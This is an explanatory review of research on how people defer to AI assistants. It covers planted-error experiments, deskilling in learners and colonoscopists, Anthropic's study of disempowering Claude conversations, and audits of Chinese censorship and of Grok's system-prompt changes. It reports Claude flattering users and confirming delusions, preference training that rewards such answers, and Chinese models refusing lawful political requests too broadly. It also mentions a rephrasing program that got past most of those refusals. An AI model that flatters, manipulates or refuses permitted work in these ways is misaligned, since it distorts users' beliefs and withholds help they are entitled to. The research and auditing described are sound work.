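Payment and immediate feedback together can make people more careful. In a later experiment with 450 participants, those who earned money for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for the other participants. Even so, they solved only 46% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, compared with 64% on a puzzle they had to do alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from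 that of the feedback, and people often get no feedback outside the laboratory.

Paying people without giving them feedback seems to help less. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, but only 6% and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another experiment, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

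When wrong answers cost participants money, they asked the AI less often and got slightly more questions right. But in one such experiment, people with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

The researchers picked questions the AI would fail, which participants had no reason to suspect. Some stronger models correctly answered most of those they were given. The study therefore shows how people respond to wrong answers but doesn't measure how often they will encounter them.

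In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning ability were more likely to accept its advice. Neither result shows that trust causes deference, since people may trust AI because its advice has worked for them before.

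### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a better adviser can be the best choice, and their results support this. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people consulted and believed a chatbot equally often whatever its accuracy, they would gain from any that was right more than about 36% of the time, and would solve 69% of the puzzles with one that was right 95% of the time. Checking every answer might raise this further, but it would take time that most people would rather spend on something else.

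The same arithmetic shows how convenience could help whoever controls an assistant. Suppose the assistant would normally answer 100 questions correctly, and its controller slants two of the answers. By these figures, the user's score would fall by less than one point, too little for him to notice. But if he asked about those two subjects, he would probably accept what he was told. People may be more wary about an election than about the price of a ball, so they might accept slanted answers about politics less often. The user still couldn't judge the two slanted answers by his good experience with the other 98.

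### Less practice and slower learning

Handing over a task also means giving up the practice that comes with it. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation, spent less time stepping through code to see what it did, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before.

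Several experiments take the AI away and test people without it, because self-reports can't show whether the lost practice matters. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three such experiments. Some participants practised fractions or reading questions with an AI that would give answers if asked, and others practised without it. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three questions, any of which they could skip.

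| Final questions | Solved, no AI earlier | Solved, AI earlier | Skipped, no AI earlier | Skipped, AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak students from the group without AI. Weak students in the AI group stayed in because the AI could solve the problems for them. The second experiment screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems in this experiment could easily be due to chance.

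The effect is unlikely to be lost skill, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The people who had used AI had practised less, and some may have been annoyed to lose it, especially as they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that AI help could slow learning, but they found no loss of ability. They gave 124 graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. For twenty minutes, some participants could spend a small part of their bonus to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. In a later test without AI, all groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, and all had improved since the start. But people who had been offered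 cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI and 87 for those whose hints had cost nearly twice as much.

The people with cheap help still suffered "deskilling" by one definition. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses the word when people decide worse without an algorithm than they would have if they had never used it. A trainee can meet that definition while getting better every week. The definition is a sensible way to measure how much AI holds a trainee back, but readers may take "deskilling" to mean that people forgot something they knew.

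The harm was larger for programmers learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, an add-on for the Python programming language that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the programmers without AI, according to InfoQ (2026).

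How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had not been given AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and curious people may both ask for explanations and learn more anyway.

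Experiments that vary the design of the AI avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues summarise a trial in high school mathematics that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Students who practised with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, but a version designed to guide them through the problems partly prevented the harm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites another 2025 trial, by Kestin and others, in which students did better with an AI tutor than with active learning in class. AI therefore doesn't have to harm learning, but a student in a hurry may prefer the version that just gives the answer.

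Results for ordinary AI tools are less encouraging overall. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In several of the studies it covered, students did better while they had generative AI, but once they lost it they had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with and without ChatGPT, and warned of a growing "cognitive debt". Their sample was small, and it would be unsurprising if people's brains did less while software wrote for them. Such recordings can't show whether people have lost the ability to write. Showing that would require testing their unaided writing over a much longer period.

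### Losing a skill already learned

The best evidence about people who already had a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

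*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists good objections from critics. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had lost skill, one would also expect the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither fell significantly.

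Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients this was about the same as at the start. These data are compatible with a small lasting decline among the experienced doctors but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths.

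Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is gone. If so, doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark something. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the software, since it did not help them.

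Other colonoscopy studies suggest that AI may not cause lasting harm to doctors' skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and others, who followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline after it was introduced. But doctors may also improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

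A better test would give AI to hospital teams in random order and compare teams that already had it with similar teams that did not yet have it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial like this, with a separate experiment on whether training can replace the lost practice. If modest training preserves the skill, relying on AI for routine work would be much less worrying.

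### Noticing when the adviser is wrong

People can lose a skill without losing control. Someone who has used a calculator for years may be unable to do long division, but will still notice if the calculator gives 200 for 40 times 50. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may no longer know the way, but she can see when it sends her down a closed road.

AI may differ from these older tools in how much of the thinking it takes over. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, by the paper's account, saved time without such a loss. The paper attributes this to students with a calculator still having to work out what to calculate, while a chatbot can take over the whole problem. Shaw and Nave call letting AI take over in this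 way "cognitive surrender".

Most studies of lost skill measure whether people can do a task themselves, such as finding polyps or solving fractions. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest to measuring the ability to spot an adviser's mistakes, because someone who supervises AI-written code has to find the errors in it. These questions produced the largest gap between the programmers who used AI and those who didn't. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them what errors look like. But all the programmers were new to Trio, so the result shows that AI can stop people from acquiring this ability. It doesn't show that people lose the ability once they have it.

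The experiments with planted errors measure whether people reject bad advice, but only on one occasion. None of the participants had relied on the same assistant for months, so the experiments can't show whether people get worse at catching its mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting errors for the same users at the beginning and end of a year.

People may also be slow to notice they are losing the ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites experiments in which people reasoned better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. The loss could also affect people who don't use AI. If trainee doctors and programmers never learn to recognise errors, the minority who can check AI's work will shrink as their teachers retire.

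### Taking the judgment back

A skilled person may still find it too much trouble to go back to working without AI. Shen and Tamkin inadvertently demonstrated this while preparing their study. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. These paid workers may simply have wanted to finish quickly, but that is also a common reason for using AI at work.

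Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes how long people expect a task to take. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, ten minutes of their own work feels like more of a burden, so they ask the AI again. This could explain why people skipped more questions after losing the AI, but the experiments did not measure how hard the work felt or test whether that feeling passes after a few days without AI.

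Flattery may make it harder to go back to asking other people for personal advice. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people came to see human interaction as more effortful and less satisfying after talking to a flattering AI. In the 2025 experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues, participants became less willing to repair a conflict with another person and more willing to use the AI again. A friend who advises an apology is at a disadvantage against an assistant that tells the user they were right, though intentions stated after a brief exchange are weak evidence of lasting dependence.

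A four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in 2025 shows why attachment is hard to study. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. Heavy use may have made some people lonely, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it.

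## What records of real use and surveys show

Researchers chose the questions in the experiments on reliance, but Sharma and colleagues studied what people ask Claude, Anthropic's assistant, when nobody has set them a task. Their study, published in January 2026, covered 1.5 million conversations and is the largest of its kind. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

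### Situational disempowerment

A single conversation can't show a lasting loss of power, so the study measures only how "situationally disempowered" people are, which is the extent to which their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She might know the facts but let the assistant pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or the reverse. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks, but be short of time and submit a comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express her position.

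By this definition, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. Deferring to a doctor is not disempowering either, unless it leads the patient to a false belief or a choice that conflicts with their values.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could mislead the user or replace their judgment. They counted disempowerment as "actualized" only if the user wrote something suggesting it had happened, such as regret over a message they had sent.

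The man who stopped checking his assistant's tax advice would probably not show up in this study, because the assistant's answers were usually right and the ratings classify help with technical tasks as harmless. The method is better at finding conversations that already look unhealthy than at finding people who depend on a good assistant and would not notice if it got worse.

### How a model rated the conversations

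To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with almost no bearing on the question, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, if a user feared a rare disease because of some common symptoms, the rating was severe if Claude confirmed the fear without caveats, and none if Claude pointed out that many conditions share those symptoms and advised seeing a doctor. Opus also summarised what happened, and software grouped similar summaries, so the researchers saw group descriptions and counts.

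The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. These are the approximate rates that Anthropic published alongside the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but assistants have so many conversations that the total could still be large. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if its rate were the same as Claude's. Other assistants have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be much higher or lower.

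The rates are rough estimates even for Claude. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, those errors would account for over 40% of the severe cases of distorted beliefs.

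Another problem is that one Claude model graded others. If the grader and the model it graded had learned the same false or slanted account, the grader would rate it as accurate. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether Anthropic steers its users.

### Verdicts, scripts and flattery

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

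In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude agreed with what users already suspected more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Some users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were following them and asked whether they were crazy. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence, and the users' theories grew. In conversations about values, people asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude called the partner toxic and told them to leave. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Users often sent these messages as written and came back for the next one.

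Users usually asked for all this and rarely objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and that Claude went along with it. That conclusion suits the company, but the descriptions support it. It also makes these cases quite unlike an informational autocracy, in which a ruler spends money to make people believe something that helps him. Nobody gains when a frightened man becomes surer that his neighbours are spying on him, except perhaps a company that wants him to keep using its chatbot.

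Potential for disempowerment was more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and one in 2,500 showed severe dependence. Some dependent users asked whether they should shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user seemed to have no working support from other people.

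The study doesn't compare Claude with human advisers, so it can't show whether Claude made people's judgment worse than the advice they would otherwise have found. Without Claude, these users might have heard similar things from friends who call their ex-partners toxic or internet forums that endorse conspiracy theories.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret taking advice don't tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but misclassified conversations could also have made the reported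 rates too high.

### Why approval can reward the harm

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. This is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. It is more worrying that users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still thought Claude was right.

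Such ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. They commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and then train the assistant to give answers that score well. Suppose a man asks whether to send his sister an angry message. One answer says she is in the wrong and improves his wording, while another asks what he hopes will happen next. He may well prefer the first. Nobody asks him again the next day, after his sister has replied, so his rating can't reflect how the message turned out. After training on many such ratings, the preference model will score the first kind of answer higher, even though nobody at the company wanted that and many of the users would later disagree.

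Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favoured disempowering ones. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 possible answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. Anthropic's training therefore seems to remove most of the bias toward disempowering answers found in raw ratings, but it doesn't make the model favour less disempowering ones. The conversations were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

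Potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The rate rose even within personal subjects, so people talking more about those subjects does not fully explain the increase. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up more of what remains. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Anthropic reports that its newer models flatter people less than its older ones, which suggests that changes in the users explain at least part of the rise. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the year.

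In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It soon withdrew the update and traced the flattery partly to thumbs-up ratings. But when it removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers.

The protesters were not asking for the April version, and some only wanted their working routines back. Even so, the company had to give way on replacing a product because people were attached to it. If attachment makes it harder to withdraw a model, it could also make it harder to correct one that turns out to be harmful. But the protests also show that users will notice and resist a sudden change.

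### How many people ask assistants about the news

Unlike usage records, which count conversations with one product, surveys count people. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. But 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, and that only 1% of people called AI their main source.

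The Pew and Reuters Institute surveys disagree about the United States. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute found no rise there or in the United Kingdom. The surveys may differ partly because someone who asks a chatbot about the news once a month can tell Pew that they do so "sometimes" but wouldn't count as a weekly user in the Reuters Institute's survey.

Either way, no AI assistant has nearly the hold on people that state television has on the retired teacher. But survey questions about chatbots probably miss much of the AI-written information people see. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. The summaries appear above the links in an ordinary search, so people see them without having to choose an assistant or decide to trust one.

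Surveys and usage records can also seem to conflict when they count different things. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults had asked chatbots about that year's elections. The corresponding share of conversations with Claude is much lower, about 0.5%. These figures are compatible because someone who asks one question about a candidate and 200 about spreadsheets counts fully in the survey, but the question about the candidate is only about 0.5% of their conversations. For a controller who wants to sway an election, the number of people probably matters more than the share of conversations, since one answer at the right moment might be enough.

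Surveys and records of use also conflict on whether people check sources, and this conflict is harder to explain. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of people in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so roughly four in ten users claim to check regularly. But Pew's analysis of Google users' behaviour in March 2025 found that they clicked on fewer links when an AI summary appeared (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*). Some of the difference may arise because search summaries are not chatbots, and people who seek out news from a chatbot tend to be unusually interested in news. Still, the Reuters Institute warns that people misremember such habits or give the answer that sounds better, so records of behaviour deserve more weight here.

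People who use chatbots think much better of them than people who don't. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find it helpful. But Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for loneliness, depression or stress. Users may know from experience that the advice is good, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The thumbs-up ratings suggest that people may also like advice partly because it agrees with them.

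Users are not blindly trusting, though. Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes come across inaccurate information. A third of the chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute survey had asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. This was especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not very free. A foreign assistant could help people there recognize when a newspaper is censored, but if the government controlled the assistant, their habit of asking it about sources would let the government decide which newspapers they believed.

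### Use at work

Use at work is growing faster than use for news. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* puts these figures at 10%, 23% and 45% a year earlier. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance but no higher than 17% in most other industries.

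So far, most employees don't describe their workplaces as needing them less. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. These figures don't measure how many decisions people now hand over to AI. Counts of daily users don't either, because they include both an employee who asks AI to tidy up one email a day and a manager who lets it rank every job applicant.

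Surveys are also a poor way to find out whether people think less. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent AI users spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort. They may be right, and may have spent the saved time on harder work. But people in experiments have misjudged how well they reason with AI, and employees could misjudge their effort too.

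### A conference that made authors explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists have had to openly address people handing their thinking over to AI. AI can now solve important open problems in their field, so someone can submit a major result without understanding it. *Explaining the New Policies*, by the organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says that such authors probably couldn't explain the result or why they had studied the problem, or suggest what to do next.

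The organisers' 99-member committee also feared it would have too many papers to discuss properly. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, the committee limited each author to five papers and expected 1,200 to 1,600 in total, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers.

STOC's instructions let authors and reviewers use AI as much as they like if they disclose it. But submissions are now public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits.

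The committee made submitting a result more trouble than generating one, so that the people presenting mathematics could still answer questions about it. Censors use friction for the opposite purpose. A computer can sometimes confirm that a proof is correct even if its author doesn't understand it. But if a field's members can't explain its results, fewer of them can tell which results matter or notice when an abstract misstates a theorem.

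The committee based the rules on what it expected to happen and doesn't report how many authors could not explain their work. It calls the rules experiments, and they have obvious gaps. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and reviewers don't have to watch the videos. The committee asks reviewers to use AI to support their judgment, not replace it, but doesn't ask them to make a video.

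Even so, these scientists noticed the problem early and changed their rules within one conference cycle, which is some evidence for Jedlička's view that societies respond to a technology that threatens them. But they had advantages that most institutions lack. The committee's members could recognise a bad explanation, and authors wanted a place at the conference enough to accept the inconvenience. A tax office can't ask every taxpayer for a twenty-minute talk on their return, and a company that asked this of its customers would lose them to competitors.

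## Audits and cases of companies and governments steering AI answers

People who have stopped checking an AI assistant's answers depend on whoever controls them. Outsiders can learn little from usage records about whether those answers are slanted, so they have to read laws and contracts, compare different assistants' answers, search training data, or catch propagandists at work. Steering is easiest to see when a government requires it by law.

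### China's rules and the companies that apply them

Rules that China issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to incite subversion or harm the nation's image, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, keeps checking services afterwards. During a campaign in 2025, it reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

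The Chinese government leaves companies to work out how to comply. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects reports of how they do so. Before training, engineers remove documents that contain forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly also makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the latter concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Finally, filters check what the model writes. Journalists from the *Financial Times* saw the model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

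### How an audit works

A user who sees one model's answer can't tell what another model would have said, so auditors ask many models the same questions and compare the answers. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. Most were about protests, dissidents and other subjects the government is known to censor, but 30 were about less sensitive subjects that people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. The researchers asked each question 100 times in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. They measured how often each model refused, how long its answers were, and how often they were completely inaccurate.

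In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate 8% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

One model's answer to a question about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, with no mention of the Great Firewall. Another model identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. But weak models produce false statements on every subject, so the error about Liu doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

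Pan and Xu also tested innocent explanations. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have struggled with less sensitive questions, but the gap on those questions was much narrower. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably part of the cause, though they stress that their study doesn't prove it. Another limitation is that most of the models they tested date from 2023.

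### Telling state control from ordinary caution

A company might train its model to avoid all risky topics, including politics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for a pattern that such general caution could not produce. They tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models that anyone can download.

Their main experiment used 216 lawful, peaceful requests from an imaginary citizen who either supported or opposed a government policy. In some, the citizen wanted help organising a petition, strike or other collective action. In others, the citizen wanted help researching and writing something alone. The researchers changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

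| Share of requests refused, in English | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| set in China | 86% | 23% |
| set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| set in an invented place | 29% | 0.3% |
| organising other people | 60% | 15% |
| researching and writing alone | 33% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels.

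The place names mattered more than general caution can explain. Concern for the user might explain part of it, because organising a protest in China can put someone in prison. The American models' refusals seem to fit this explanation, since they refused almost nothing except requests to organise people in China and, by the study's figures, refused nearly half of those. But the Chinese models also refused 24% of requests to write something alone in support of the government, which would endanger hardly anyone.

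The study mainly tests King, Pan and Roberts's idea that Chinese censors fear collective action more than criticism, and draws on Guriev and Treisman only for background. Among the Chinese models, asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused 54% of requests for help organising in support of the government, which a ruler worried only about his reputation for competence would have no reason to block. But they also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising, as a ruler protecting his reputation would want.

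The models could distinguish criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled solitary criticism 95% of the time. The developers may have made the models refuse too broadly because the regulator punishes them for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. Training data, or safety training on other subjects, could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these causes. It is therefore good evidence that the refusals follow a political pattern, but not that the state imposed it.

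Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political ones. This simpler comparison is misleading, because about a quarter of the possible ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models would produce a difference at least that large. The difference also disappears when two of the American models are left out.

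Audits that count only refusals can also miss much of the steering. The Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. On a separate set of requests in English, many about helping an authoritarian government, a program that kept rephrasing the question got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals. Most people won't try dozens of wordings, so the refusals work like the friction Roberts describes.

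### Pressure through government contracts

The United States has no equivalent licensing system, but its government is a large customer. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Developers may still build in ideological judgments if users can readily see them, which developers can ensure by disclosing a model's instructions or other documentation.

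The order applies only to what agencies buy, but it could also affect ordinary users, because a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate one for the government. Ball and Hackemann describe the order's political background as growing pressure on companies to fit their models to the administration's agenda. This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show whether the pressure had any effect. Auditors could compare model versions from before and after the order, but developers change so much between versions that it would be hard to say what caused any difference.

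American law may protect users better from their government than from AI companies. Ball and Hackemann think that the Constitution would probably prevent the government from requiring censorship, but that the First Amendment might protect a company that slants its own model.

### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the assistant Grok, publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with. Ball and Hackemann report that these involved subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary gender, and that Grok's tone changed soon afterwards. The changes apparently came through its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. Rewriting a system prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately, whereas changing what a model learned in training takes time, money and expertise.

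In May 2025, Grok began telling users about a supposed white genocide in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Ball and Hackemann treat this as deliberate promotion of Musk's politics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, after xAI told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The company removed the instruction and apologised.

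People noticed both episodes almost immediately because Grok posts its replies publicly on X and the replies were bizarre. Grok's shift on ordinary political questions was harder to see, and journalists had to compare its answers over time to document it.

### The same methods for safety and censorship

Ball and Hackemann's main argument, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is that a developer who can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can use the same method to make it withhold information about a historical massacre. Filtering training data, rewarding preferred answers, writing guidelines and screening output all work regardless of who decides what is harmful. Making these methods harder to get around therefore strengthens censorship as well as safeguards.

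Ball and Hackemann discuss why some people might want safety research to stop, though they don't want that themselves. A libertarian could say that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that ways of getting past a model's restrictions safeguard freedom, as VPNs do under the Great Firewall. Others might think the danger is exaggerated, because a government can ban a model it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones.

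The best defense of steering is that every developer has to do it to some extent. Someone must choose the training data and decide what counts as a good answer, and people don't agree on what neutrality would look like. Ball and Hackemann accept this, but they count steering as misuse when it violates human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. They want developers to disclose their methods, at least to independent auditors, and users to have models from different companies to choose from.

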